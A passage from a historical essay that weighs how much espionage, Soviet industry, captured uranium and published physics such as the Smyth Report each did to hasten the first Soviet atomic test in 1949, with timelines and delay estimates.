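| 1950 | 258 | 1,623 | 86% |

American analysts correctly thought that Soviet ore was poor, but it was much poorer than they supposed. In 1949 miners in Central Asia dug 407,500 tons of ore to obtain 200 tons of uranium. That is about 2,000 tons of ore for each ton of metal, compared with two tons of the rich ore available to the Americans. Even so, if output in 1949 was steady, the Soviets had mined about 1,500 tons of uranium by the middle of that year, while the American ore estimate at that time allowed for 850.

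The uranium shortage also ended earlier than the CIA believed. By the end of 1947 the mines had produced at least 335 tons, while American analysts expected one Hanford-type reactor to need about 100 tons for its first load. From then on, the plants that had to turn uranium into plutonium probably held the Soviets back more than the mines did.

Boris Chirkov, the first director of the Central Asian mines, recalled Stalin telling him that the Americans expected a Soviet bomb in 10 to 15 years. Stalin thought the Americans would need about five years to arm their air force with atomic bombs, and said Kurchatov had promised a Soviet bomb by then if he could get the uranium. Hindsight may have affected Chirkov's memory of this forecast, because the programme's first official target was 1947. But his account suggests that the Soviet leadership also saw uranium as the main condition for building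 a bomb.

These figures make it harder to credit the bomb to Soviet resources alone. In each year from 1947, at least three-quarters of the recorded uranium came from countries that the Red Army had occupied or that Moscow dominated, and the first reactor ran largely on uranium that Germany had stockpiled. The Soviets found, seized and refined this uranium, but they would have had much less of it if they had won the war without taking Saxony.

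### What the German specialists did

About 200 specialists came from Germany after the war, and by the end of 1948 there were about 300, including skilled workers. Shamberg says they accepted contracts. Manfred von Ardenne and the Nobel prizewinner Gustav Hertz each headed an institute near Sukhumi on the Black Sea, where they worked mainly on separating uranium isotopes.

Nikolaus Riehl made the most useful German contribution to the first Soviet bomb. His team at Elektrostal developed the production of pure uranium metal, which every Soviet reactor needed. After RDS-1 exploded, he became the only German to receive the Soviet Union's highest civilian honour, Hero of Socialist Labour. Russian writers boast that Soviet specialists learned to make the metal in six months, when the Americans had taken 23, but part of the credit belongs to Riehl and his wartime experience.

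The Germans' influence elsewhere was limited. The Soviets kept them away from the design of the weapon. In 1948, when the new gas diffusion plant near Sverdlovsk kept breaking down, Kikoin invited some of them to inspect it. They spent a couple of days there and said they were astonished by its size and technical level, but they could not help. The story comes from Petrosyants, who had a patriotic reason to favour it, but it is plausible because the German wartime programme had never built anything comparable.

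### From the first reactor to the plutonium

Kurchatov's experimental reactor started on 25 December 1946, with 45 tons of uranium and about 400 tons of graphite. The Moscow Electrode Plant had replaced all its equipment to make the graphite pure enough. The reactor was the first in Europe, but Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Soviet Nuclear Weapons Program* (1997) describes it as apparently based on an American reactor at Hanford. Kurchatov's team used it to work out the dimensions and controls of the much larger reactor that would make plutonium for the bomb.

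That reactor, at a closed site called Chelyabinsk-40, reached its full power of 100 megawatts on 22 June 1948. Vannikov and Kurchatov lived near it for more than a year during its installation and first months of operation. It broke down repeatedly, and in January 1949 the engineers shut it down for major repairs, restarting it at the end of March. Holloway remembers the shutdown as lasting a year, but Shamberg's dates put it at two or three months, after half a year of interrupted operation. Shamberg draws on detailed technical histories and is more likely to be right.

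The next plant dissolved the uranium from the reactor and extracted about 100 grams of plutonium from each ton. At that rate, the 6 kilograms in a bomb like the Trinity device would have required about 60 tons of uranium and nearly 700 tons of nitric acid. American analysts had assumed 200 to 400 grams a ton, so in this case, unlike usual, they underestimated the difficulty of the Soviet task.

The extraction plant delivered its first product in February 1949. On 14 April a third plant sent Kurchatov an 8.7-gram piece of plutonium metal. In early August it finished the two hemispheres for RDS-1, and the bomb exploded on the 29th.

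This sequence is the best evidence that industry set the date. By Shamberg's account, the designers had solved all their problems by January 1949, seven months before the plutonium was ready. But they spent those months testing the bomb's components. The design had also fallen well behind schedule. In June 1946 the government ordered experimental bombs by 1 September 1947. In February 1948 it moved the deadline for the plutonium bomb to 1 March 1949, blaming unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties with the major components. The design and the plutonium were finished fairly close together, and a faster reactor might have exposed further delays at the weapons laboratory.

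### What copying the design left to do

The Soviets built RDS-1 to an American design, which is the obvious objection to this view. Khariton answered that a drawing could not supply the factory, and the example of the enrichment plant supports this. The engineer Russell McNutt had given the Soviets designs for the American gas diffusion plant, and the Smyth Report confirmed that the process worked. The Soviet plant, begun in late 1945, still needed thousands of machines running without interruption and filters with about a million pores per square centimetre.

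When the first machines started in 1948, equipment failed and the uranium gas decomposed inside. Beria visited, gave the staff three months to fix it, and told them to "prepare rusks", meaning food for prison. Even after the repairs, the plant could enrich uranium to only 75 per cent instead of the 94 per cent the designers wanted, so another plant with a 6,000-ton electromagnet had to finish the enrichment. The Soviets had stolen plans and official confirmation for this route too, but it still took them until 1951, about two years longer than plutonium.

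Shamberg is less convincing when he plays down what the spies supplied. He writes that the designers knew the layout of the nuclear charge but had no intelligence on how to detonate it. That is hard to reconcile with what David Greenglass had passed on about the explosive lenses. The Soviets still had to make lenses that worked, but they had some intelligence to start from.

Khariton and Smirnov also argue that copying the American bomb delayed a better Soviet one. Soviet designers began experiments on their own version in the spring of 1948, reported in 1949 that it would be better than the American design, and tested it on 24 September 1951. It weighed about half as much as RDS-1 and exploded with the force of 38,000 tons of TNT. Khariton and Smirnov call it "twice as powerful" as RDS-1, a slight exaggeration given the 22,000 tons that Nuclear Weapon Archive lists for RDS-1.

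The 1951 test shows that Soviet designers understood implosion well enough to improve on it. It doesn't show that they would have invented implosion on their own, because they had been studying Fuchs's description for more than two years before they began. Shamberg says the bomb used enriched uranium, while Nuclear Weapon Archive calls it an improved plutonium bomb. If Shamberg is right, some of the difference in performance may have come from the material rather than the design.

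### Who wanted the credit

Russian accounts of the project come largely from the institutions that built the bomb. Shamberg relies heavily on a 1995 collection whose chief editor was Russia's minister of atomic energy. *The development of the first Soviet atomic bomb* (Goncharov and Ryabev, 2001) came from the same ministry and from the weapons centre that Khariton had led. Khariton had received a million roubles, a car, a mansion and a country house for RDS-1. His colleagues had reputations to protect, since many learned only in the 1990s that they had been following an American design.

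The intelligence officers had just as much at stake. Pavel Sudoplatov, who made some of the boldest claims for the spies' importance, had a career to vindicate. He had headed the bureau that translated and processed their reports, and had later spent about 15 years in prison.

The most useful statements are therefore the ones that went against the speaker's interest. Khariton admitted in 1992 that the first bomb was a copy, although this diminished his achievement. In May 1994 Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service declared that scientists had made the decisive contribution and that intelligence had played a "subsidiary part". This went less against its interest than Khariton's admission went against his, because the Russian state had reason to prefer a national triumph to a theft. Holloway, an outsider with no such stake, told the museum that Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without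 the intelligence, though more slowly.

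## The view that the knowledge could not be kept secret

Some of the people who built the American bomb thought the monopoly had to end because the basic science was already widely known, not because of spies or Soviet factories. The Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), argued that scientists everywhere knew the principles of the bomb before the American project got under way in 1940. What they didn't know was whether those principles could be turned into a useful weapon, and Hiroshima showed that it was possible. After that, any great industrial country with competent scientists and engineers could eventually build one. Smyth had written the official report that critics said had helped the Soviets, so he had a reason to think the report mattered little.

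The case rests on three disclosures: the physics scientists published before they began censoring themselves, the Smyth Report of August 1945, and the bombing of Hiroshima.

### Physics in the journals

Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission, and signed his patent over to the British Navy to keep it secret. Ord knows of only one other person who had the idea before 1939, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. After Hahn and Strassmann published their results, the idea became obvious, and Enrico Fermi, Robert Oppenheimer and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie all had it within about a week of one another.

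Szilard tried to persuade Fermi and Joliot-Curie not to publish, though a bad cold delayed him. On 17 March 1939 he and Edward Teller debated the matter with Fermi in Washington. Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to accept the majority's decision. A day or two later they learned that Joliot-Curie's team was publishing anyway. Its articles appeared in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April, and the second showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. On 29 April the *New York Times* ran an article about the possibility of huge fission explosions, and German officials held a secret meeting on the subject.

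Voluntary secrecy could work only if every group that could make the discovery agreed to it. If three groups had each been 80 per cent likely to keep quiet, the chance of all three doing so would have been only about one in two.

That October Rudolf Peierls published a method for calculating critical mass, which *Rudolf Peierls’ 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication* explains. The calculation needs three measured quantities: ν, the number of neutrons that each fission releases, and σf and σs, the effective target areas that a nucleus presents for fission and for scattering a neutron. Peierls combined them into a single number ξ, where

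ξ² = (ν − 1)σf / (σs + νσf).

If ξ is close to 0, each fission barely replaces the neutron that caused it, so a chain reaction can grow only in a much larger sphere of material than it would need if ξ were close to 1. Peierls gave a formula for the critical radius at each extreme. The modern value of ξ for uranium-235 is about 0.51, and the average of the radii from his two formulas is within 5 per cent of the radius that later theory gives. Mass grows with the cube of the radius, so the error in mass is about 14 per cent.

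Peierls had no reliable measurements to put into the formulae, so he published them without a figure for any real material. In early 1940 he and Otto Frisch roughly estimated "a pound or two" for uranium-235 and sent the figure to the British government in a secret memorandum. But the method was already in print, and Zeldovich and Khariton used it for their 10-kilogram estimate in 1941. In his interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, David Holloway says Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish the paper.

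German physicists could have read the same paper. Their leading theorist, Werner Heisenberg, had once employed Peierls as an assistant, yet he was still unclear about the critical mass when he heard about Hiroshima on the radio. The paper was useful only to people who thought of applying it to nearly pure uranium-235.

### The campaign to stop publishing

Szilard's first attempt at secrecy had failed, but American scientists began another in late 1939. According to *Declassifying Classified Information*, it had succeeded by the middle of 1940, and the scientists ran it themselves because the military wasn't interested. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would work as a moderator, and stopped a colleague from publishing the idea of a plutonium bomb. Niels Bohr objected because he thought science had to be open and stand above national disputes.

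One important paper still got through in 1940, when Edwin McMillan's team at Berkeley announced the discovery of neptunium in the *Physical Review*. Scientists working on fission protested because they saw what it meant for their secret research. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues then discovered plutonium and submitted two letters to the same journal, but the details weren't published until after the war, according to a review in *Inference* of a history of nuclear secrecy.

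The protesters had good reason to worry, though the Soviets overlooked the neptunium paper until their spies told them about plutonium in 1943. Smyth's claim that scientists anticipated plutonium before 1940 is therefore too strong, at least for the Soviet Union. German scientists anticipated it in July 1940 and the British in early 1941.

Graphite is a similar case. Soviet physicists reported in the *Physical Review* in 1940 that it was a good moderator, which was the finding Szilard had talked Fermi out of publishing. The Germans, who had measured graphite wrongly and given up on it, apparently never noticed. A country could use a published result only if somebody there read it and understood why it mattered. This counts against the idea that secrecy was futile from the start. Keeping the American graphite work out of print may have helped leave the Germans with their mistake, even though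 another team had published the correct answer.

By Ord's account, the censorship itself alerted the Soviets. In 1940 they noticed that the names of prominent physicists and chemists were disappearing from the journals, and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb. The date seems early, since the scientists' agreement took full effect only in the middle of that year. Ord doubts that the Americans could have avoided this. They might have asked their best-known physicists to keep publishing on harmless subjects, but that would have taken up the time of the people the project needed most. In any case, the Soviets could learn from the missing names only that the Americans took the bomb seriously, and in 1941 the Soviet government lowered the priority of its own work.

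### Why Groves released the Smyth Report

In March 1944 the project's leaders asked Smyth to write a general account of their work. In the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, he wrote that citizens were ultimately responsible for national policy and needed information to judge it. He intended the report for engineers and scientists, who could explain the subject to everyone else.

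Groves wanted the report for nearly the opposite reason, to limit what people disclosed. About half a million people had worked on the project, and after the war they would scatter and talk. Reporters would piece together the rest, and Groves feared that the leaks would start a quarrel among scientists that would end up in Congress. An official account would show everyone exactly how much they could say. OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports* quotes the warning that anyone who revealed more would risk "severe penalties under the Espionage Act". Smyth noticed that people who wanted to tell the public as much as possible supported publication, and so did people who wanted to tell it as little as possible.

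Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* reproduces the rules that Smyth and Richard Tolman, one of Groves's scientific advisers, drew up for what the report could include. An item had to be important for understanding the project or truly useful to American scientists. It also had to be something that competent scientists already knew or could work out once they knew the project had succeeded, something with no real bearing on making bombs, or something that 15 scientists could discover in a college laboratory within a year.

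Quist says that each item had to pass all three tests, but the rules join the last two with "or". The looser reading fits the published report better, because the report described factories that no college laboratory could have reproduced. The rules also show that Smyth and Tolman expected the bomb's success to reveal a good deal by itself.

The report left out the construction of the bomb, including implosion, and the nature of the barriers in the gas diffusion plant. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, a group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had worked on radar and sonar during the war but not on the bomb, held seminars on the physics behind the report and turned their notes into a book, which they submitted in 1946. Security concerns delayed it until 1948, and officials persuaded them to drop their discussion of implosion. Physicists without access to the project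 had therefore learned or guessed enough about implosion to worry officials, though describing the principle was much easier than making explosive lenses that worked.

### The deleted sentence

The Army printed about 1,000 copies of the first edition in August 1945. One paragraph explained reactor poisoning, in which some of the products of fission absorb neutrons and slow the chain reaction. Its last sentence revealed that an unforeseen effect of this kind had almost stopped the Hanford reactors from working. The cause was xenon-135, which builds up as a reactor runs and can shut it down. Groves had considered the subject a borderline secret. The new edition that Princeton University Press published in September omitted the sentence.

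The Soviets based their Russian translation mainly on the Princeton edition but included the missing sentence. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who reviewed the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet expert had gone through the report in great detail. The deletion probably did more harm than leaving the sentence in, because it marked poisoning as something the Americans wanted to hide. Gordin, quoted in a Shepherd Express review of his book on the end of the monopoly, says that knowing that something is off limits is often as valuable as knowing what it is. The censorship was also inconsistent, since the British edition and a 1947 American reprint kept the sentence.

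By November 1945, the Soviets were probably asking about reactor poisoning. That month Beria's officers sent a physicist, Yakov Terletsky, to Bohr in Copenhagen with 22 questions that Kurchatov and his colleagues had prepared. In the Soviet record, *The Interrogation of Niels Bohr* (1945), Terletsky asks whether a reactor slows down as fission waste builds up inside it. Wellerstein (2012), in *What Bohr told Beria*, takes this as a reference to xenon. The Soviets may not yet have compared the two editions of the Smyth Report, because spies could have told them about the problem. In 1962 Smyth still listed the behaviour of xenon among the major secrets that the report had kept. He was only half right, because the first edition revealed the trouble xenon had caused, though it did not name xenon.

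### A textbook or a confirmation

Ord thinks the Smyth Report would have greatly helped most countries but was of relatively little use to the Soviets, because it mainly confirmed what their spies had already told them. Gordin gives it more weight. He describes it as a general guide to separating isotopes, a checklist of problems to solve, and a primer in nuclear engineering for the thousands of engineers and workers whom the Soviet government drafted into the project.

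The two are thinking of different readers. Kurchatov already had the stolen documents but could show them to very few people, while anybody could read the Smyth report. The Soviets published the translation so widely that Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn got hold of a copy for two nights in a labour camp, and he later lectured on it to fellow prisoners in a Moscow jail. For an engineer who could not see the stolen documents, the report may well have been the best available introduction to the work.

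Gordin's case is weaker for the date of the first test. RDS-1 used plutonium, so help with isotope separation could not have brought the test forward. The report could have done so only by training the people who built and ran the reactors and plutonium plants.

Bohr's interview supports Ord's point about confirmation. Nearly everything Bohr said was already in the Smyth Report, but Kurchatov recorded that Isaak Kikoin was quite satisfied with the answer about how the Americans obtained uranium-235. Wellerstein points out that this answer was useful only if the Soviets had not trusted the published version. He also suspects that Kurchatov exaggerated the interview's value to please Beria.

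Groves thought the press would soon find out which methods had worked, so he could safely reveal that much while keeping the details secret. American critics at the time made the broader complaint that knowing which methods had worked was the most useful thing a rival could learn, and that its engineers would discover the details once they started. Some scientists close to the project said the report revealed substantially everything they had known at the end of 1942, when they were two and a half years from a bomb.

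### Proof that a bomb would work

Ord describes the feasibility of the bomb as a single bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The answer was valuable because governments before 1945 did not know whether a bomb would take years or decades, or even roughly how much it would cost. A government that gave up too early would lose everything it had spent. Ord compares this to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the winner gets the prize.

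Suppose, using invented figures, that a bomb is worth $3 billion to a government and would cost $1 billion to develop. If the government thinks the chance of success is one in five, the expected return is $600 million, which is less than the cost. If it knows that the bomb will work, the expected return is $3 billion and the project is worthwhile, even though the physics and the factories are the same.

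Germany and Japan did not have this proof. The historian Alex Wellerstein says in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?* that both thought a bomb was not feasible during the war, so they weren't looking for an American one. When Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, asked Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists weren't serious.

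Knowing that a problem can be solved also helps scientists solve it. In 1940 Soviet physicists calculated that a reactor with its uranium and moderator evenly mixed would need enriched uranium, which they could not make. Szilard had realized the year before that lumps of uranium spaced out in a lattice would work better. In 1943 Soviet spies reported that the British and Americans were designing reactors to run on natural uranium. According to Ord, the Soviet physicists then reconsidered the even mixture and almost immediately thought of the lattice themselves.

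Hiroshima's effect on Stalin is harder to isolate. Before the Trinity test, Soviet agents had reported that the Americans would explode a plutonium device around 10 July with an expected force of 5,000 tons of TNT. Stalin therefore had good evidence that a bomb was close, but he did not order the crash programme until two weeks after Hiroshima. The bombing proved that the weapon worked, but it also showed how destructive it was and that the United States would use it. In the example above, proof raises the chance of success, while fear of the United States raises the value of having a bomb. Either could make a government willing to pay for one, and no one can say how much each contributed to Stalin's decision.

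### Knowledge without uranium and factories

Every government learned in August 1945 that a bomb was possible, and any of them could buy the Smyth Report. Bethe and Seitz expected that almost any industrial nation would need about five years to build a bomb. After the Soviet Union, the next countries to test one were Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. If knowledge had been the main obstacle, the gaps between them should have been much smaller.

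The clearest example is Britain, which took seven years to build a bomb even though its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew far more than the published report contained. Part of the delay was political, because the British government did not formally decide to build a bomb until January 1947, but it then needed more than five years to produce the material and the weapon. The critics of the Smyth Report had implied a timetable in which a country that started in August 1945 with everything the Americans had known at the end of 1942, and kept up the American pace, would have a bomb by early 1948. The Soviets also had a stolen weapon design, but they took until August 1949, after the shortage of uranium and the trouble with their first production reactor.

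Those who thought secrecy hopeless mostly accepted this. Smyth wrote that any country would need an enormous engineering and industrial effort. A British diplomat told Groves in November 1945 that Bohr believed the Soviets already knew all the essential secrets and that the Americans were ahead only in production and experience of it. Bohr's answers to Terletsky count against the first half of that claim. He refused to give the exact number of neutrons released in fission, which matters for calculating critical mass. He also said that spontaneous fission was too rare to matter, although it was the reason Los Alamos had needed implosion. The Soviets knew from their spies that it did matter, and could not have learned this from the journals, the Smyth Report or the news from Hiroshima.

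The importance of industry does not make long-term secrecy any more promising. In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to chair a committee on what further information to release, with Oppenheimer among its members. Quist quotes its conclusion that concealing scientific information could not contribute to national security "in any long term". The committee thought tight control was probably justified if war was likely within five or ten years, but that it would weaken the country disastrously later, perhaps in twenty years. In August 1946 the project's four senior reviewers went further and told Groves that hiding "the facts of nature" even for a year or two was bad for the country.

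Congress took the other side. The public wanted to keep the monopoly, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put very strict controls on atomic information. The Act came into force on 1 January 1947, a week after Kurchatov started his first reactor.

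## How many years each cause was worth

Spies, Soviet industry and published physics all helped end the American monopoly in August 1949. They can be compared by estimating how much later the first Soviet test would have come without each one. Officials and historians have published such estimates for espionage since 1950, but hardly anyone has for the other causes. Estimates for those causes here must therefore rely on the Soviet programme's dates and the experience of other countries.

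### Published estimates for espionage

American officials gave the earliest figures. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that Klaus Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. According to a press report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, he added that Fuchs was one of only about 150 people in the United States who knew how to make the bomb. Fuchs's knowledge explains how much he could tell the Soviets, but not how long they would have needed to find it out themselves.

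*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American programme for Congress, concluded that four men had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The committee reasoned by analogy that the American programme would have been at least 18 months further on by 1951 if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviets learned from spies by the end of 1945. For example, the Americans had built three uranium plants at Oak Ridge using different methods and later relied almost entirely on one.

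The analogy is weak because the Americans ran those methods side by side, so knowing the best one in advance would have saved them more money than time. That knowledge was also no help with a plutonium bomb like RDS-1. The committee's list of spies was inaccurate too. The committee ranked the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo second to Fuchs, though it conceded that he might have passed on nothing before he fled east in September 1950, a year after RDS-1. It left out Theodore Hall, whose spying was still secret.

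The historian Richard Rhodes estimated two years, the only one of these figures based on a timeline. Ord explains that the estimate comes mainly from the Soviets learning about the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of August 1945. That is 29 months earlier, so Rhodes assumed that most of the time saved in learning about the route was also saved in building the bomb.

According to Carnegie Quarterly, David Holloway wrote in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from spies. Subtracting 1949 gives the two to three years sometimes credited to him. But the first Soviet bomb, RDS-1, exploded at the end of August 1949, so the delay would have been anything from 16 months, for a test at the start of 1951, to 40 months, for one at the end of 1952. Holloway attributed the dates to "the best estimates", and they look like an informed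 judgment rather than a calculation.

Soviet and Russian scientists tend to give lower figures. In Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), Georgy Flerov, who helped discover spontaneous fission, tells the writer that the spies saved one or two years at most, because everything still had to be worked out and made in the Soviet Union.

| Source of estimate | Time saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
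| Dean | 1 to 2 years, by Fuchs alone | Judgment |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | At least 18 months | Analogy with the American programme |
| Rhodes | 2 years | Schedule: when the Soviets learned of plutonium |
| Holloway | 16 to 40 months | Judgment, citing other estimates |
| Flerov | 1 to 2 years at most | A participant's judgment |
| Kovalchuk and colleagues | About 1 year | Judgment of the Kurchatov Institute |

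American officials had to explain why the Soviet bomb surprised them, and Soviet physicists had reason to defend their own achievement, so the overlap between their estimates is mildly reassuring. But some sources probably agree because they repeat one another, as happened with the five-year forecasts of the 1940s. The Federation of American Scientists gives about two years "according to some estimates", and the website Weapons and Warfare gives one to two.

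### When the design and the plutonium were ready

The first test needed both plutonium and a working weapon, so its date depended on whichever came later. Let S be the slack, the number of months by which the designers finished ahead of the plutonium. Let L be the extra months they would have needed without the stolen design. Then

delay to the test = L − S, or zero if L is smaller than S.

By Shamberg's dates, the design work had up to seven months of slack, from January to early August 1949, or almost none if the designers needed that time to test components. If they had needed 12 more months without the stolen design, the test would have come 5 to 12 months later, and if they had needed 24 more, 17 to 24 months later.

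L is harder to estimate. The weapons laboratory opened in the spring of 1946 and took about 33 months to reach the stage it was at in January 1949. It had Fuchs's description from the start, since he sent the full version in either June 1945 (The New York Review of Books) or October 1945 (Ord). Without spies, the designers would probably have discovered in about mid-1947 that plutonium required implosion. If they had then taken the same 33 months, they would have reached that stage in the spring of 1950, about 15 months late, and the test would have slipped by 8 to 15 months. If inventing the explosive lenses had taken another year, the test would have slipped by 20 to 27 months, to some time in 1951.

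The delay could also have been much shorter. Los Alamos gave up on a plutonium gun in the summer of 1944 and tested an implosion bomb about a year later. Soviet designers who worked that fast from mid-1947 would have finished before the plutonium was ready, so not having the stolen design would not have delayed the bomb. But Los Alamos had been studying implosion since 1943, and its people were unusually well qualified.

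The Soviet supply of enriched uranium put a rough upper limit on the delay, because a gun-type uranium bomb does not need implosion. Holloway's interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History dates the first supply to 1951. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80 per cent. According to Ord, the bomb would have worked with less, but a new plant might still have taken until 1952 to produce enough.

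So even if Soviet designers had never mastered implosion, they would probably have had a bomb within about three years of the actual date. Three years is a rough limit. Spies had also supplied plans for the separation plants, so without any espionage the enriched uranium might have come later. But if plutonium had looked hopeless, Stalin would have put more money and labour into enrichment, and the uranium might have come sooner.

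### If the Soviets had learned of plutonium in 1945

Rhodes's two-year estimate concerns plutonium production rather than weapon design. Even if no spy had mentioned the plutonium route and Soviet engineers had first read about it in the Smyth Report of 12 August 1945, they would still have known about it before they had the money to make plutonium. Stalin ordered the crash programme eight days after the report.

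The Soviets would have lost their wartime preparation. Kurchatov had been designing his experimental reactor since 1943, according to The New York Review of Books. But he had too little uranium to build it during the war. The reactor started in December 1946, 16 months after the Smyth Report, and the designers could have used those months to catch up while the factories purified uranium and graphite.

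A rough calculation suggests that catching up was feasible. Kurchatov's laboratory had 25 scientists in April 1944. If that many had worked only on reactors for the whole 29 months, a generous assumption, they would have done 725 person-months of work. A hundred scientists could have done that in just over seven months if the work had divided evenly. Some of it would not have, since one experiment often has to wait for another. Even so, a delay of up to a year seems more likely than Rhodes's two years.

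A better argument for his figure is that without intelligence, Kurchatov might not have had a wartime laboratory at all. In April 1942 Flerov, who had noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics, wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. According to The New York Review of Books, it is doubtful that the letter would have been enough without the reports from British and German sources. Without a wartime laboratory, Kurchatov would have had to assemble a team from nothing in August 1945. He could have done so much faster than in wartime, but his colleagues would have lacked the experience they had gained since 1943.

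### What the uranium was worth

Kurchatov estimated that the uranium oxide found in Germany saved a year on the experimental reactor. Shamberg's mining figures allow a rough estimate of how much time all the foreign uranium saved on the bomb.

With only the uranium from their mines in Central Asia, the Soviets would have started their production reactor about seven months later than they did, if refining the ore and loading the reactor took six months. The mines produced 66 tons in 1947 and 136 in 1948. The experimental reactor needed 45 tons and the production reactor perhaps another 100, which was the American analysts' figure for a Hanford-type reactor. At a steady rate, the mines would have reached the total of 145 tons at the end of July 1948, and the production reactor would have started in January 1949.

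The real delay could have been shorter, because the calculation leaves out whatever Central Asia produced before 1947, and Stalin would have sent more miners there. It could also have been longer, because the experimental reactor would not have started until early 1948, too late to teach the engineers much about the larger one. The effect on later bombs would have been far greater, because Eastern Europe's share of the supply kept growing.

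### Why the savings cannot be added

Adding these figures up, with a year for the stolen design, most of a year for foreign uranium and so on, can easily give too high a total. Suppose that losing the design would have delayed the test by 12 months, and that losing the uranium would also have delayed it by 12. Losing both would still have delayed it by only 12 months, not 24, because the designers and the reactor engineers were working at the same time.

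The total can also be too low, when one cause could have replaced another. The Soviets learned about plutonium from both the spies and the Smyth Report. Either source alone would have given Kurchatov this information, though the report came more than two years after the spies' account. Removing just one therefore causes a fairly small delay. Removing both might have delayed the Soviet bomb by years, because Soviet scientists would have had to work out for themselves that a reactor could run on natural uranium and that its plutonium could go into a bomb.

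For the same reasons, dividing the credit into shares, such as 40 per cent for spies and 60 per cent for industry, has no clear meaning. The number of years each cause was worth depends on which other causes are still in place.

### Britain, France and China

Other countries offer a check on these estimates, because they built their first bombs with different amounts of knowledge and money. In the table, each country's time starts from its government's decision to build a bomb.

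| Country | Decision | First test | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 5 years 9 months |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5 years 2 months |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 9 years 9 months |

The decisions are harder to date than the tests. Britain had approved a plutonium reactor about a year before it decided on a bomb, so counting from the decision understates how long the work took. The French prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, approved a secret programme in December 1954, but a formal order to prepare a test came only in April 1958. The Soviet Union already had a small project when Stalin ordered the crash programme.

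At the French pace, the Soviets would have tested their first bomb in October 1950, and at the British pace in May 1951. Those dates are 14 and 21 months after the actual test, RDS-1, which is close to the usual estimates of how much time espionage saved. But that does not confirm the estimates, since the countries also differed in wealth, industry and urgency. China was much poorer, and the Soviet Union withdrew its help partway through the Chinese program.

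Britain is the most informative case because its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew much of what the spies had passed on. Fuchs, one of those scientists, returned to Britain in 1946 and soon headed theoretical physics at Harwell, the main British atomic laboratory, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Britain also had better access to uranium, through its half of the Combined Development Trust. Both countries first tested a plutonium implosion bomb, yet Britain took 21 months longer than the Soviet Union to get from decision to test.

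About half of that difference arose before either country had a working production reactor. The Soviets took 34 months to bring theirs to full power, and the British took 45 months to start their first one, at Windscale in north-west England. The United States had stopped sharing atomic information in 1946, which slowed the British, but it was not helping the Soviets either. The most likely explanation for the gap is that Stalin gave the work more labour and a higher priority than a democratic government short of money could.

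The knowledge was still useful, because without the experience of Los Alamos, Britain might have taken seven or eight years to build a bomb.

### Lags for later weapons

Ord lists the years in which the first five nuclear powers developed a fission bomb, a fusion (hydrogen) bomb and an intercontinental missile. Subtracting the American dates gives each country's lag in years.

| Country | Fission bomb | Fusion bomb | Intercontinental missile |
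|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Britain | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| France | 15 | 16 | 26 |
| China | 19 | 15 | 12 |

Some of these numbers need qualification. The 1953 Soviet test got most of its energy from fission, and the Soviet Union first tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the United States. Britain bought its missiles from the United States. The missile dates also seem to mark when the weapons entered service, since the Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in 1957, before the United States had a successful full-range flight.

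A country that had caught up on one weapon could still be slow to catch up on the next if it had other priorities. France fell further behind, while China caught up a little with each weapon and overtook France on the hydrogen bomb.

The Soviet hydrogen bomb also shows that stolen information can fail to save any time. Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that reports from the United States first interested the Soviets in such a weapon, and that their scientists tried until early 1954 to build a working version of the design Fuchs had described. They found the idea behind their first true hydrogen bomb only after that, whereas the Americans had found the same idea in the spring of 1951. The Soviets were three years behind in both finding the idea and testing the bomb.

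Hans Bethe had predicted this in 1952, arguing that every important point of the early American programme had been wrong, so the Soviets would fail in the same way if they followed it. Fuchs had also passed on one idea that later proved central, using radiation to compress the fuel. But Holloway reports that Soviet designers did not understand its significance in the late 1940s, and neither did the Americans until 1951.

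Spying may have slowed the Soviet hydrogen bomb by keeping one group on a design that could not work, though news of American interest also made the work more urgent. The Soviets still lagged by less than the four years they had taken to match the American atomic bomb, for which the stolen design did work. By 1949 they had the reactors, laboratories and experienced teams they had lacked in 1945. The length of a lag is therefore a poor guide to how much espionage helped.

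### A range for each cause

Each row of the table gives a plausible delay to RDS-1 if that cause had been absent and the others had stayed in place. The delays overlap, so they cannot be added.

| Cause removed | Delay to the first test | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weapon design | 0 to 27 months, perhaps about a year | Fair: the dates are good, but the time needed to invent implosion is a guess |
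| Early news of the plutonium route | 0 to 12 months | Fair: uranium was too scarce to use the news before 1945 |
| All espionage | 1 to 2 years, possibly 3 | Fair: mostly judgments, but consistent with the programme's dates |
| Foreign uranium | About 6 to 12 months | Weak: depends on how fast Soviet mines could have grown |
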